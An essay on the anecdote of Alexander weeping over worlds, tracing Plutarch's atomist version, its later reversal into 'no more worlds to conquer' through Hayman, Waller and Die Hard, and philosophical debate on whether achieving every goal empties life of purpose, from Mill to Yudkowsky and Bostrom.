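# Alexander weeping for worlds to conquer

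## Plutarch's story of Alexander and the infinite worlds

Alexander the Great, king of Macedon from 336 to 323 BC, conquered the Persian empire and led his army as far as India before he died in Babylon at the age of thirty-two. The story that he wept over worlds exists in two contradictory versions. In the later version, which most people know, he weeps because there are no more worlds to conquer. In the version told by Plutarch, a Greek biographer and essayist who wrote around AD 100, he weeps because there are infinitely many worlds and he is not yet master of one. The later version has become a stock image of the loss of purpose that sets in when someone has reached every goal worth pursuing. Plutarch used the story to explain why people who already have a great deal are unhappy.

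Plutarch tells the story in a few lines of his essay *On Tranquillity of Mind*. Alexander began to cry while listening to Anaxarchus, a philosopher who travelled with him on campaign, talk about the infinite number of worlds. His friends asked what was wrong. In the translation on Perseus, a digital library, he asked in reply whether it was not worth tears that, when the worlds are infinite in number, "we have not yet become lords of a single one". The anecdote ends there, without a response from Anaxarchus, and Plutarch does not say when in Alexander's career it took place.

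### What Anaxarchus meant by a world

The Greek word translated as "world" is *kosmos*, which had a technical sense in the school to which Anaxarchus belonged. Readers who meet the line on its own often take the worlds to be countries beyond those Alexander knew, but he had inherited one country and conquered many more, so he could not truthfully have complained that he was not yet lord of one. Nor did anyone suppose that there were infinitely many countries.

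Anaxarchus came from Abdera in Thrace, the home town of Democritus, who was born about 460 BC and founded ancient atomism with his teacher Leucippus. Diogenes Laertius writes in *Vitae philosophorum*, a collection of philosophers' lives, that Anaxarchus studied under Diogenes of Smyrna, who had studied under Metrodorus of Chios, and that some said Metrodorus had learned from Democritus himself.

The atomists taught that only atoms and void exist. Infinitely many atoms move through a limitless void, where they collide and hook together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democritus*, a circular motion gathers some of them into a whirl, and clusters form inside it to produce a *kosmos*, which eventually disintegrates. Since neither the atoms nor the space run out, this process isn't restricted to one place. The early Christian writer Hippolytus, in *Democritus; His Duality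 of Principles; His Cosmogony*, reports that Democritus thought these systems varied widely. Some have no sun or moon, while others have larger ones than ours, or more of them. Some lack animals, plants and all moisture. They lie at unequal distances, some growing while others shrink, and they are destroyed by colliding with each other.

In a letter that Diogenes Laertius preserves, Epicurus, an atomist of the generation after Anaxarchus, defines a world as "a circumscribed portion of the universe". It contains an earth, stars and all other visible things, and a boundary cuts it off from the infinite. If Anaxarchus meant roughly the same, Alexander's position was worse than the country reading suggests. A king who held every land and sea would still hold only part of one world, because the sun and stars belong to it too, and no army could reach the others.

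The doctrine also suggested which school a philosopher belonged to. Tim O'Keefe, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anaxarchus*, points out that in antiquity only the atomists characteristically held that there are infinitely many worlds, and that the remark would make no sense coming from an Aristotelian, who believed in exactly one. Plutarch knew this dispute well. In his *The Obsolescence of Oracles*, also at Perseus, a speaker recalls that Plato ruled out an infinite number of worlds but was unsure about a limited number, and allowed some probability to as many as five. The dispute was about whole universes, not countries.

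### The argument around the story

Plutarch wrote the essay for his friend Paccius, a leading court speaker who had military commanders among his friends and had asked for something on tranquillity. A mutual acquaintance was about to sail for Rome, so Plutarch compiled it quickly from his own notebooks. In the opening pages, included in the fuller text at Perseus, he compliments Paccius on remembering that an aristocratic shoe does not cure gout, nor a diadem a headache. He argues that money and fame bring no peace of mind unless their owner can enjoy them when present and not miss them when absent. This requires reason, trained in advance to restrain the passionate part of the soul when it "does not have what it wants".

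Plutarch then rejects two popular remedies. One is to do less. He quotes a saying that a man who wants tranquillity must not engage in many affairs, and replies that idle people suffer too. Laertes, the father of Odysseus, lived in the country for twenty years with one old servant and grieved the whole time. Achilles sat out the fighting beside his ships and pined for war. Plutarch thinks tranquillity depends on the worth of a person's occupations, not their number. The editor traces the saying to Democritus and thinks Plutarch misunderstood it, since Democritus did not advise giving up public life altogether.

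The other remedy is to change one's circumstances. Plutarch compares people who try this to seasick passengers who move from a small boat to a ship, and then to a warship, but remain sick. Changing oneself does help. A sick man who loathes fine bread and delicate cakes will enjoy a coarse loaf with olives once he is well. Plutarch says that reason changes a person's attitude to every kind of life in the same way, and he then tells the story of Alexander weeping.

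Plutarch contrasts Alexander with Crates, a Cynic philosopher who owned a beggar's bag and a threadbare cloak and who spent his life "jesting and laughing as though at a festival". Crates was a pointed choice because he came from Thebes, a city that Alexander had destroyed. Aelianus, in *Claudius Aelianus His Various History*, relates that Crates gave his estate to the Thebans and later left the restored city, saying that he had no need of one "which Alexander or some other may subvert". We don't know whether Plutarch had that remark in mind, but it closely fits his contrast between Alexander, who cannot be content with a large part of the earth, and Crates, who has arranged his life so that Alexander has nothing to take from him.

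Two more pairs follow. Agamemnon, lord of many men, is caught in what Homer calls a mesh of never-ending cares, while Diogenes the Cynic, up for sale as a slave, lies on the ground and makes fun of the auctioneer. Told to get up, he asks the man to suppose he were selling a fish. Socrates talks philosophy with his friends in prison, while Phaethon, son of the sun god, climbs to heaven and weeps there because no one will give him his father's horses and chariot. Plutarch reverses the order in this last pair, so the passage begins and ends with someone weeping at the height of good fortune.

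In every pair, the person in the enviable position is miserable and the one in poverty, slavery or prison is cheerful. If position determined happiness, their moods would be reversed. Plutarch uses a second shoe comparison to conclude that people's dispositions "make their lives like themselves", just as a foot shapes a shoe and not the reverse. He also corrects a Pythagorean maxim that habit makes the best life sweet. He thinks wisdom makes the same life both best and sweetest.

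Plutarch's six hand-picked figures, two of them from legend, show that power is not enough for contentment and that poverty does not rule it out. They do not show that circumstances have no effect on contentment, which the shoe image, taken strictly, seems to require. Anaxarchus seems to have held a related doctrine, that nothing is good or bad by nature and that a person who grasps this will stay calm in misfortune. O'Keefe (2020), in *Anaxarchus on Indifference, Happiness, and Convention*, with good reason calls this line of thought "wildly implausible" as an account of someone drenched and shivering in the cold. The same doubt applies to Plutarch's Socrates, and more so to his Diogenes, but hardly to his Alexander, who is neither cold nor in chains. Alexander has only heard a lecture, and his misery comes entirely from comparing what he has with what there is, so disposition decides his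 contentment if it decides anyone's.

Alexander is therefore an example of insatiable desire. O'Keefe also reads the anecdote this way, as an illustration that even the most powerful man alive could not get all he wanted, and that it would be wiser to fit one's desires to the world. Plutarch's details do not suit a story about success that has gone flat, because his Alexander says "not yet" and is tormented by endless goals. News of other worlds might cure a man who had run out of goals, but it makes this Alexander weep. Anthony Madrid, writing in The Paris Review, observes that the scene shows a conqueror at the beginning of his career. Plutarch's lines are undated and cannot support that as biography, but Madrid is right about the ambition, because Alexander has barely started when measured against infinitely many worlds.

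### Valerius Maximus, Juvenal and Aelian

The story predates Plutarch. Valerius Maximus tells it in Latin in his *Memorable Doings and Sayings*, a handbook of examples for speakers and moralists. Heurist's *Valerius Maximus Memorable Doings and Sayings* dates the handbook to AD 14–37, before Plutarch was born. In *Book 8, chapters 8-15*, the story appears in the chapter on the desire for glory. It comes just after an anecdote about the Athenian commander Themistocles, who could not sleep for thinking of another general's trophies, and a little before one about the man who burned down the temple of Diana at Ephesus so that the whole world would know his name.

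Valerius's Alexander has an insatiable appetite for praise. When Anaxarchus tells him, on the authority of Democritus, that there are innumerable worlds, he cries out that he is wretched. He sheds no tears, and no friends ask him what is wrong. In the Latin, he complains that he has conquered *ne uno quidem*, "not even one", and Henry John Walker's 2004 translation, which Madrid prints, follows this. The version adapted from Samuel Speed's 1678 translation has "not conquered all of one", which implies that he has conquered some of it.

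Valerius's closing comment is a little odd. He remarks that a possession large enough to house all the gods was too narrow for this man, yet Alexander has just lamented that he does not possess it. Valerius seems to have slipped into describing a king who has the world and finds it cramped. He also leaves out any contented pauper like Crates, so he uses Alexander only to warn against the love of glory and does not make Plutarch's broader claim about disposition.

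The Roman satirist Juvenal focuses on Alexander's feeling of being confined. *Satires*, a reference article on Juvenal's poems, dates them to about AD 100–127, which makes him roughly Plutarch's contemporary. In A. S. Kline's translation of *Satire X*, a poem about the foolish things people pray for, a world "was not enough for that youth from Pella", the Macedonian city where Alexander was born. He seethes at the narrow limits of his universe like a prisoner on Gyara or Seriphus, two tiny Aegean islands, but after entering Babylon he has to be content with a coffin. Juvenal places him between Hannibal, who crossed the Alps but ended up as a topic for schoolboys' speeches, and Xerxes, who set out with a huge fleet and came home in a single ship.

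Juvenal does not mention Anaxarchus, the lecture or the lament. He adds Alexander's death, which imposes the limit that Alexander would not accept while he lived. His lines come nearer than any other ancient telling to the later version, since his Alexander finds the world too small. But this Alexander chafes because he still wants more room.

Aelian, a writer of the third century AD, treats the story as comic. In *Varia Historia* 4.29 (numbered 4.28 in Sententiae Antiquae's translation, *Countless Universes and Critical Horses*), he says he cannot keep from laughing at Alexander if, on hearing of the endless worlds in Democritus's writings, Alexander really was upset at not being master even of "the one we all share". He asks how much harder Democritus would have laughed, since "laughter was his job". Democritus was known in antiquity as the laughing philosopher, and Juvenal also describes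 him laughing at people's anxieties, their delights and sometimes their tears. Aelian's version also omits Anaxarchus, and Alexander is upset but does not weep. Aelian's "if" may express slight doubt that any of this happened.

### Whether the conversation took place

The conversation probably never happened. Valerius, the earliest of these four writers, wrote more than three centuries after Alexander's death, and Plutarch more than four. Madrid wonders whether Plutarch took the story from Valerius, but both may just as well have drawn on a lost Greek collection. In either case, Plutarch would not be an independent witness. O'Keefe writes in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the conversation "almost certainly never took place" and that someone made it up to illustrate that ambition is insatiable.

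The other ancient evidence about Anaxarchus gives little reason for more confidence. O'Keefe counts barely four pages of it in the standard collection, and much of that is versions of the philosopher's death, in which he taunts a tyrant who is having him pounded in a mortar. Other writers told the same story about an earlier philosopher, Zeno of Elea, and stories of this kind passed easily from one famous person to another.

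The surviving anecdotes also disagree about Anaxarchus's character. In *Life of Alexander* 52, Plutarch portrays him as a flatterer. Alexander has killed his friend Cleitus in a drunken rage and lies weeping on the floor. Anaxarchus walks in shouting that a conqueror should himself be the law, and that Zeus keeps Justice seated beside him so that whatever the master of the world does may be just. Plutarch says this cheered the king but made him more vainglorious and lawless. In Diogenes Laertius, by contrast, Anaxarchus challenges the king's belief that he is a god by pointing to a bleeding wound and remarking that this is blood, not the fluid that runs in immortals' veins. Plutarch attributes the same joke to Alexander himself. The French scholar Jacques Brunschwig, whose study the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, argues that the anecdotes are too ambivalent to make Anaxarchus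 a simple flatterer.

The disagreement affects how readers interpret the lecture on infinite worlds. A courtier might have offered the other worlds as further prizes for a king who deserved them all, while an ironist would have mentioned them to show Alexander how little he ruled. Plutarch reports only the lecture's topic and Alexander's tears, though the ironic reading would fit better with his example of Crates.

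## How the story changed to no worlds left to conquer

In the later version, Alexander looks over everything he has taken and weeps because there are no more worlds to conquer. This keeps the king, the tears and the worlds from Plutarch's anecdote but reverses almost everything else. In Plutarch, Alexander weeps because there are infinitely many worlds and he has not yet conquered even one. His grief comes from having more to do than anyone could ever finish, rather than from having nothing left to do.

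### From Wyatt to Waller

The early English translators kept Plutarch's version. Sir Thomas Wyatt, a poet at the court of Henry VIII, translated the essay for Catherine of Aragon in 1527. In the text printed in Madrid's Paris Review essay, Wyatt's Alexander asks whether it is not worth weeping over that there are infinite worlds "and we are nat yet lorde of one". In Philemon Holland's 1603 translation, which reached far more readers, Alexander likewise says "I am not yet the lord of one".

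John Calvin, the Protestant reformer, wrote between the two, in a commentary on the Psalms published in 1557. Psalm 146 warns against trusting in princes, whose thoughts perish on the day they die. Calvin's example is "the insane Alexander of Macedon", who heard that there were other worlds and "wept that he had not yet conquered one". Calvin adds that soon afterwards a funeral urn was big enough for him. This is still Plutarch's version, because Alexander weeps over worlds he has yet to conquer.

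Campus Mawrtius' *The pretense of a classical education* (2006), a blog post that quotes the passage, raises the possibility that the later version began with a misreading of Calvin. Calvin mentions Alexander's tears right beside his death, so a careless reader could think he wept at the end of his career. The wording may also have contributed, since the English translation quoted in the post changes Plutarch's "infinite" worlds to "other" worlds. This could suggest that Alexander already ruled this world, although in Plutarch he rules none.

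The earliest known appearance of the later version is from 1628. Madrid mentions an item from that year without naming it, almost certainly an epigram in *Quodlibets, Lately Come Over from New Britaniola, Old Newfoundland* by R. H. (Robert Hayman, who governed a small English colony at Harbour Grace). "Great Alexander wept, and made sad moan," the epigram begins, "Because there was but one World to be won." Hayman wrote the poems in Newfoundland, but Elizabeth Allde printed the book in London, though Madrid jokes that the item came out in "medieval Canada".

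Hayman wrote the epigram for Sir William Alexander, the chief promoter of a colony in New Scotland, and complimented him by playing on his surname. Wise men like Sir William, he says, "Conquer new Worlds which that Youth never knew". The couplet reduces Plutarch's infinity of worlds to one, and its Alexander grieves because there are too few worlds rather than too many. Two of the three reversals are therefore in place by 1628. The third, the timing, is left open because the couplet does not say whether Alexander had already conquered the one world.

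The poem also suggests how the reversal became easy to make. Hayman uses "world" to mean a stretch of land across an ocean, as in "the New World". A conqueror could run out of worlds in that sense, but not in the atomists' sense, so Plutarch's complaint stops making sense under Hayman's meaning. The misreading persists in Just One More Thing's *Benefits of a Classical Education*, a newsletter essay on the quotation, which quotes Plutarch correctly but then says that by worlds he means "other countries".

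Edmund Waller's 1655 panegyric to Oliver Cromwell is harder to assign to one version. The line "When for more worlds the Macedonian cried" could mean that Alexander cried because there were many worlds he lacked or because there were none left to conquer. The next lines lean towards the later version. Alexander, having subdued one world, did not know that the sea-goddess Thetis was hiding "another yet" in her lap, reserved for Cromwell. (This is probably Britain, since Waller goes on to praise Cromwell for taming the Scots.) In Plutarch, by contrast, Alexander weeps because someone has told him about the other worlds.

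Ten years later the new version appears in French, in Molière's *Dom Juan* (1665). The hero wishes, like Alexander, that there were other worlds, so that he could extend his conquests in love to them. Someone who believed, as Plutarch's Alexander does, that there are already infinitely many worlds would not wish for others to exist. Campus Mawrtius therefore seems wrong to count Molière among the writers who still understood the original.

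### From schoolbooks to *Die Hard*

By the nineteenth century the line was commonplace. Campus Mawrtius found variations on it throughout English grammar and composition books, and in an 1842 book review whose author wrote that Alexander "wept for other worlds to conquer, the books tell us". The reviewer finds this ridiculous because the army had only marched in one direction through countries about two-thirds the size of the United States. The phrase is as ambiguous as Waller's, but the reviewer must have had the later version in mind, because Alexander weeps after the marching. "The books tell us" suggests that the reviewer expected his readers to know the story.

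"There are no more worlds to conquer!" appeared in a 1927 *Reader's Digest* article, according to a note on Wikiquote. The newsletter Just One More Thing could not trace the article, and every other page it found cited Wikiquote. It still suggests that the new formulation began there. Hayman's couplet is three centuries older, which rules that out, although the magazine may well have helped to fix the modern phrasing.

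Television then applied the line to a man with nothing left to acquire. In "Of Late I Think of Cliffordville", a 1963 episode of *The Twilight Zone*, an ageing robber baron called Feathersmith complains to a janitor, "I've got everything there is to get but I'm still hungry." The janitor replies with the full later version of the story, in which the tears come after the conquests: "He cried because he had no more worlds to conquer." Feathersmith doesn't recognise the line, and the janitor has to explain that it is about Alexander the Great. Malcolm Jameson's "Blind Alley", the 1943 short story behind the episode, does not contain the line, so the adaptation added it.

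The action film *Die Hard* (1988) used the quotation twenty-five years after *The Twilight Zone* and 360 years after Hayman, though many people believe the film invented it. Hans Gruber, the thief played by Alan Rickman, says, "And when Alexander saw the breadth of his domain, he wept ..." He then credits the "benefits of a classical education". That is the wording in Just One More Thing, and Campus Mawrtius has the same words without the opening "And". Madrid, who admits that he remembers little of the film, paraphrases the line as "And Alexander wept, seeing as he had no more worlds to conquer". Gruber doesn't name an author in any of the three versions, so people who say that he quotes Plutarch have supplied the name themselves.

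### Madrid's three passages

Madrid gives the most developed account of where the later version came from. He thinks an eloquent seventeenth-century English reader, whom he nicknames John Miner, read Plutarch in translation, then misremembered and merged three passages. One is the anecdote about Anaxarchus, in Holland's 1603 translation. The other two, from Thomas North's 1579 translation of Plutarch's *Lives*, are the boy Alexander's complaint that his father's victories would leave him nothing to conquer and a story about Julius Caesar.

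While in Spain, Caesar read a history of Alexander's deeds. He was sad for a good while afterward, then burst into tears. When his astonished friends asked why, he answered that he had good reason to be sad, because Alexander at the same age had already conquered so many nations, while he himself had so far "done nothing worthy of my selfe".

The Caesar story adds less to the mixture than Madrid needs. Caesar weeps because he has done too little, and Madrid himself remarks that this is much the same grief as in the Anaxarchus anecdote. That anecdote already supplied the tears. The Caesar story could contribute the picture of Alexander's career as finished, and complete enough to make another general despair. The boy's complaint matters more, because neither of the other passages contains the idea of conquest running out. In North's version, the young Alexander says that he will have "nothing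 left me to conquer", which is strikingly close to the modern line.

North's phrase resembles the modern line, but the earliest line, Hayman's "but one World to be won", doesn't sound like North at all. If an English reader had built the later version of the story from North's phrase, the phrase ought to appear in the earliest line.

Madrid's main evidence is that the later version appears in English within a few decades of the translations by North and Holland. He argues that few people could have misremembered the original Greek because few could read it. But people who couldn't read Greek already had translations in other languages. North worked from Jacques Amyot's French, so French readers had the *Lives* before English ones did, and Wyatt had used the French scholar Guillaume Budé's Latin translation of the essay. The examples may also cluster in English partly because Madrid, an English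 speaker, found them through a quick Google search.

Hayman is also an awkward fit for John Miner, because he had a real classical education and Madrid imagines someone who, like Gruber, was only pretending to have one. According to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Robert Hayman (1575-1629)*, he graduated from Exeter College, Oxford, in 1590, and the book with the Alexander epigram also includes his translations of John Owen's Latin epigrams and of two letters by Rabelais from the French. He may have read North and Holland, as most literate people did, but he didn't need them.

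Hayman's couplet looks closer to Juvenal, who wrote in a satire that one world was not enough for the youth from Pella. Juvenal's line opens with *unus*, "one", and Hayman has both the single world and "that Youth". Juvenal's Alexander doesn't weep, so the tears must have come from somewhere else, and Plutarch is the obvious source. The idea that the couplet merges Juvenal's cramped world with Plutarch's tears is only a guess, but it explains Hayman's words better than Madrid's three passages do, and any schoolboy who knew Latin could have combined the two.

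### Before 1579

To his credit, Madrid says that examples of the later version from before 1579 in a language other than English would prove him wrong. He also partly undermines his own case at the end of the essay by bringing in Valerius Maximus, whose Latin handbook anyone could have misremembered at any point in European history. Valerius is a more likely source of the later version than Madrid allows. A reader who remembered Valerius's closing comment, about a man who found the world too narrow, but forgot the lament before it would already be halfway to the later version.

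A brief search of Latin and some Spanish texts found no true example from before 1579. The closest is Walter of Châtillon's *Alexandreis*, which Ashurst (2012), in *Alexander the Great*, dates to between 1171 and 1181 and calls one of the most successful long Latin poems of the Middle Ages. By the end of the poem, Alexander has conquered Asia and returned to Babylon, and a poisoned drink is waiting for him. He is about to start a campaign in the west, after which he plans to look for a second world, the Antipodes, because he finds one world too cramped. Walter calls him a madman who would remain a pauper even if he subdued the whole earth.

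Other passages in the poem express similar ideas. Purple Motes' *Alexander the Great's lesson for men* prints and translates two of them. In one, Alexander calls himself "the world's one and only king". In the other, Walter's epitaph for him says that five feet of marble were enough for a man for whom the world had not been enough. John of Hauville's *Architrenius*, a Latin satire finished in 1184, puts an Alexander who "had thirsted for worlds" into a little urn, much as Calvin later would.

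Walter does not quite refute Madrid, because his Alexander doesn't weep and is greedy for another world he has in view, rather than at a loss. But two of the reversals already appear in Walter, four centuries before North. The infinite universes have become regions of the globe that an army might reach by ship, and Alexander complains at the end of his career instead of the start. Anyone who had read Walter needed only to remove the Antipodes and add the weeping to get the later story. A true example may still turn up in French, Italian or German, which are the obvious places to look next, and a short search that found none is weak evidence that none exists.

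Another ancient passage, missing from Madrid's list, comes closer to the later version than any of his three. It appears in the *Regum et imperatorum apophthegmata* (*Sayings of kings and commanders*), which has come down among Plutarch's works, though the Attalus edition notes that he probably did not write it. Holland's volume of 1603 included the collection. In the passage, the emperor Augustus hears that Alexander, who had completed nearly all his conquests by thirty-two, "was at an utter loss" about what to do with the rest of his life. Augustus is surprised that Alexander did not think it a greater task to set his empire in order than to win it.

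The Augustus anecdote does not mention tears or other worlds, and the word "nearly" matters, since something evidently remained to be done. It does, however, show a conqueror at the end of his conquests with no idea how to fill his time. The later version therefore has some ancient basis. Its wording is modern, but the idea that Alexander might have run out of purpose is ancient. Whoever first recorded that idea was sceptical of it, because Augustus treats the problem as Alexander's failure to notice the harder job.

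### The halt in India

The historical Alexander did not run out of places to conquer. In 326 BC his army reached the Hyphasis, now the Beas, in the Punjab, and refused to go any further. Arrian, who wrote the fullest surviving history of the campaigns more than four centuries later, gives him a speech there, which is reprinted in The Art of Manliness' *Speech of Alexander the Great*. Alexander complains that the men no longer follow him "with your old spirit" and asks whether they are to go forward on his advice or turn back on theirs. He then lists what they have won together, including Ionia, the Hellespont, Phrygia, Phoenicia, Egypt, Babylon, Susa and Persia. Arrian doubtless composed much of this himself, but the speech makes an odd contrast with the line in *Die Hard*, because Alexander surveys the breadth of his domain and offers it as a reason for carrying on.

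In Plutarch's *Alexander*, the king responds to the refusal by shutting himself in his tent and lying on the ground, saying that to retreat is to admit defeat. His friends reason with him and the soldiers crowd round the entrance, crying and wailing, until he gives way. Only the soldiers weep in this scene, and they weep because they fear there is more land to conquer.

Alexander was still preparing a fleet for an expedition to Arabia when he died at Babylon in 323 BC. At the beginning of his seventh book, Arrian passes on reports of much larger schemes, including a voyage round Africa into the Mediterranean and a campaign against Sicily and southern Italy. *A Plutarchan Parallel to Arrian Anabasis 7.1* (2010) observes that historians have spent much of the past century arguing over the sources for these last plans. Some of the grander ones may be later inventions, but the Arabian expedition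 alone contradicts the later version of the story, in which Alexander had no worlds left to conquer. Arrian would not vouch for the other plans either, but he was confident that Alexander would never have stopped, even if he had added Europe to Asia and the British Isles to Europe, and that once he had no rival left he would have competed against himself.

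## Whether meeting every goal would leave life without purpose

People who repeat the later version of the story disagree with Arrian. They take it for granted that a conqueror who has won everything has nothing left to live for, and they often mean the same of a champion, a rich man or a whole civilisation. The quotation comes without an argument, but one is easy to supply:

1. A life has a purpose only while some goal worth pursuing remains unmet.
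2. There are only so many goals worth pursuing.
3. Each success uses one up.
4. Enough success therefore leaves a life without purpose.

A finite number of goals would be a worry only if it were small enough for someone to achieve them all. Even an infinite number would be little comfort if all the goals left were dull.

### Mill's crisis

John Stuart Mill, in his *Autobiography* (1873), describes asking himself this question at the age of twenty. Since first reading the philosopher Jeremy Bentham he had wanted to be "a reformer of the world", and he had congratulated himself on choosing a goal he could always make some progress towards but never completely attain. In the autumn of 1826 he asked himself whether he would be happy if every change in institutions and opinions that he hoped for could happen at that very instant. He writes that "an irrepressible self-consciousness distinctly answered,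 'No!'", and he felt he had nothing left to live for.

Mill still had goals, since almost none of his reforms had happened, but they lost their appeal when he imagined reaching them. This is in one way worse than running out of goals, because new ones would not help someone who expects no joy from reaching any of them. But he says he was already in "a dull state of nerves" when he asked himself the question, so his answer may have been a symptom of his depression and not its cause. His own explanation was his education. His teachers had used praise and blame to attach his feelings to the good of mankind, and his habit of analysing everything had worn those attachments away.

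Mill came to feel that the flaw in his life "must be a flaw in life itself", rather than a trouble peculiar to him. He applied the exhaustion argument to a civilisation, wondering whether, if the reformers succeeded and everyone was free and comfortable, pleasures would stop being pleasures without struggle and privation to sustain them.

He even worried that music would run out. The octave has only five tones and two semitones, he reasoned, so the number of ways to combine them is limited. Few of those are beautiful, and composers must already have found most of them. He was right that the combinations are limited but very wrong to conclude that music was running out. Verdi, Wagner and the blues all came later. Seven notes give about 80 million billion different sequences of twenty notes, before anyone varies the rhythm or the harmony. If one in a billion were beautiful, there would be 80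 million beautiful tunes.

Mill began to recover when a scene in a French memoir moved him to tears, and he recovered further when he read Wordsworth in 1828. The poems seemed to him a source of joy that had "no connexion with struggle" and that every improvement in people's lives would make richer. If he was right, happiness at least does not depend on unmet goals. The crisis also taught him that people find happiness only by aiming at something else, such as the good of others or an art pursued for its own sake. This second lesson is hard to reconcile with the first, because it implies that people always need something to aim at, even though someone absorbed in a poem isn't aiming at anything.

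### The Alexandrian condition

The philosopher Bernard Suits brought Alexander's name into the philosophy of utopia. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Suits imagined a society whose machines supply everything anyone wants, and he argued that people there would spend their lives playing games. He defined a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles, so it's the one kind of striving that abundance cannot make pointless. *Bernard Suits’ Utopia of Gameplay* (Yorke, 2019) has a chapter on "The Alexandrian Condition", and the quotation marks suggest that the phrase is Suits's own.

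The condition is the boredom and meaninglessness that would strike newcomers to such a utopia. In a later article, the same philosopher compares these newcomers to freshmen and says that some might choose suicide, while the survivors would eventually learn to play games so good that they gave life meaning again. The name fits only the later version of the story, in which Alexander weeps because he has no worlds left to conquer. In Plutarch, he weeps because there are infinitely many worlds and he has not yet conquered one.

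Suits thought that people should start designing these games at once, in case utopia came early and they had nothing to do. Yorke objects that nobody living now can imagine what such games would be like, because a culture without practical needs would be too different from our own. We therefore have no good reason to accept that playing them would be the ideal way to live. This objection to Suits's claim about the ideal life seems fair, but it doesn't challenge the smaller claim that the games would be worth playing.

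Most of the recent debate does without Alexander. Its stock characters are a man who makes table legs and, in one case, Napoleon.

### Yudkowsky's fun theory

The example of the table legs comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence who wrote a series of blog posts on "fun theory" in 2008 and 2009. Fun theory is his name for the study of what would keep life worth living once people have solved today's problems.

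Yudkowsky concedes part of the exhaustion argument. He agrees that some goals, such as curing cancer, make a poor long-term meaning of life because people can complete them. The purpose of curing cancer is to get rid of the disease, so a researcher who has spent twenty years on a cure should still accept one from somebody else. Other activities are worth doing for their own sake as well as for the result, and he thinks a long life should rest on those.

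He illustrates this with a joke about computer games. Machines do all the work, so people play games instead. The games turn out to require effort, so programmers write software to help with the hard parts, until someone realizes it would be simpler to make the games easy. Eventually the game is just a screen that reads "YOU WIN" forever. Nobody wants that, which suggests that players value the playing itself, and they can keep playing after they win.

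A runner can still get bored, and Yudkowsky takes up boredom in *Complex Novelty* (2008). He starts with Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, who has made 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching two hundred thousand. Before that, Peer contributed to group theory, wrote more than three hundred comic operas and studied the brain for sixty-seven years. Yudkowsky is horrified because he thinks Peer has run out of better things to do. A commenter replies that the software running Peer's mind picks his vocations at random, and that table legs happened to come after opera. The commenter has a point, since in the quoted passage the software does impose new vocations at random intervals. If so, Peer is content because he was engineered to be, and his case is little evidence about whether challenges run out.

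Yudkowsky thinks people might run out of challenges because learning "uses up fun". Someone who solves a Rubik's Cube for the first time may discover that a certain sequence of moves swaps a few pieces and leaves the others in place, or that some arrangements are impossible. They learn much less from the second cube. A quick learner should therefore run out of challenges sooner than a slow one.

But a chimpanzee, which learns slowly, cannot understand the cube at all. As a mind grows, some problems become too easy to be interesting while others become solvable, and a person who has solved the cube will find it easier to invent group theory. Yudkowsky thinks a growing mind gains far more interesting problems than it loses. Even if the number of worthwhile problems grew only with the square of a mind's size, he argues, each level would have far more of them than anyone could bear to solve before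 moving on to the next. The square is just an illustration, and nobody knows the true rate.

He then looks for a series of problems that provably never becomes routine, and offers the Busy Beaver numbers. They concern Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. Each machine has a fixed number of internal states, and its rules determine, for every state and symbol, what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. With two symbols, there are 64 possible machines with one state and 20,736 with two. If all the machines with a given number of states start on a blank tape, some eventually halt and the rest run forever. The Busy Beaver number for that number of states is the most steps any of the halting machines takes.

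The first four Busy Beaver numbers are 1, 6, 21 and 107. When Yudkowsky wrote, mathematicians believed but had not proved that the fifth was 47,176,870. An online collaboration proved it in 2024. The sixth has more than 2,800 digits.

No single program can calculate every Busy Beaver number. If one could, you could use it to find out whether any given machine ever halts. You would calculate the number for machines of that size and run the machine for that many steps. If it was still running after that, it would never stop. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this question for every machine. For a related reason, any fixed, consistent set of axioms can determine only finitely many Busy Beaver numbers, so mathematicians who wanted the rest would always need new ideas.

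This is a good answer to the claim that there are only so many things to discover, but a weaker one to the claim that only so many are *worth* discovering. *Complex Novelty* acknowledges that few people would want to spend eternity studying the behaviour of slightly larger Turing machines, and Yudkowsky calls the example suggestive, not conclusive. Another commenter sees no difference between solving the nth irrelevant mathematical problem and making the nth table leg.

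In a further post Yudkowsky considers people who, like the young Mill, live to help others. They would have nobody left to rescue. He thinks a real altruist would be glad, and that the loss is trivial beside the grief of a mother watching her child die. But he doesn't dismiss it, because people are happier when they care about something outside themselves, and altruism is one of the things he would want to save. He expects there would still be friends, family, truth, art and freedom to care about, but no more problems so urgent that it makes no difference who solves them.

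### Bostrom's solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) asks the same question about a more extreme future, a "solved world" in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose and people can alter human nature as they like. This goes well beyond the end of paid work. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, writes that exercise is pointless if tiny machines can condition your body while you sleep, and so is study if an AI can edit the knowledge into your brain.

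The trouble in a solved world is partly exhaustion, where goals run out, and partly pre-emption, where machines achieve them first. Pre-emption is the worry behind Lederman's *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*. Bostrom is gloomier than Yudkowsky about exhaustion. He expects interesting discoveries to peak around the arrival of machine superintelligence and later to become rarer than in the most stagnant periods of history, so his hopes for the solved world rest mostly on things other than discovery.

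Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, presents these hopes in his *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* as answers to people with increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating. The least strict would accept engineered satisfaction. Technology could make a walk in the woods feel like the birth of a first child, or supply a feeling of deep meaning. In the Clearer Thinking interview *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom warns against sneering at this. He thinks pleasure may turn out to be the most important single thing in utopia, however trite that sounds.

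People who want their pleasure to be about something could appreciate art and knowledge. Someone with enhanced faculties could spend centuries on great books and scientific truths already discovered. Scott Alexander reports that Bostrom is unsure whether the supply of possible art would last a billion years. If it ran out, people could adjust their sense of what is interesting and enjoy finer distinctions.

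Small pleasures don't have this problem. Bostrom suggests that "the 162,330th cup of tea" on your 200th birthday may be worth as much as one you drank a century earlier. The number is almost certainly an allusion to Peer's total of table legs, which is one lower. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* also allows that people shouldn't get bored with some things, but it roughly defines the novel as whatever still has something to teach, and by then the tea has nothing left to teach. Both can be right, since tea is nobody's purpose in life, and the example shows that a person can have good days without one.

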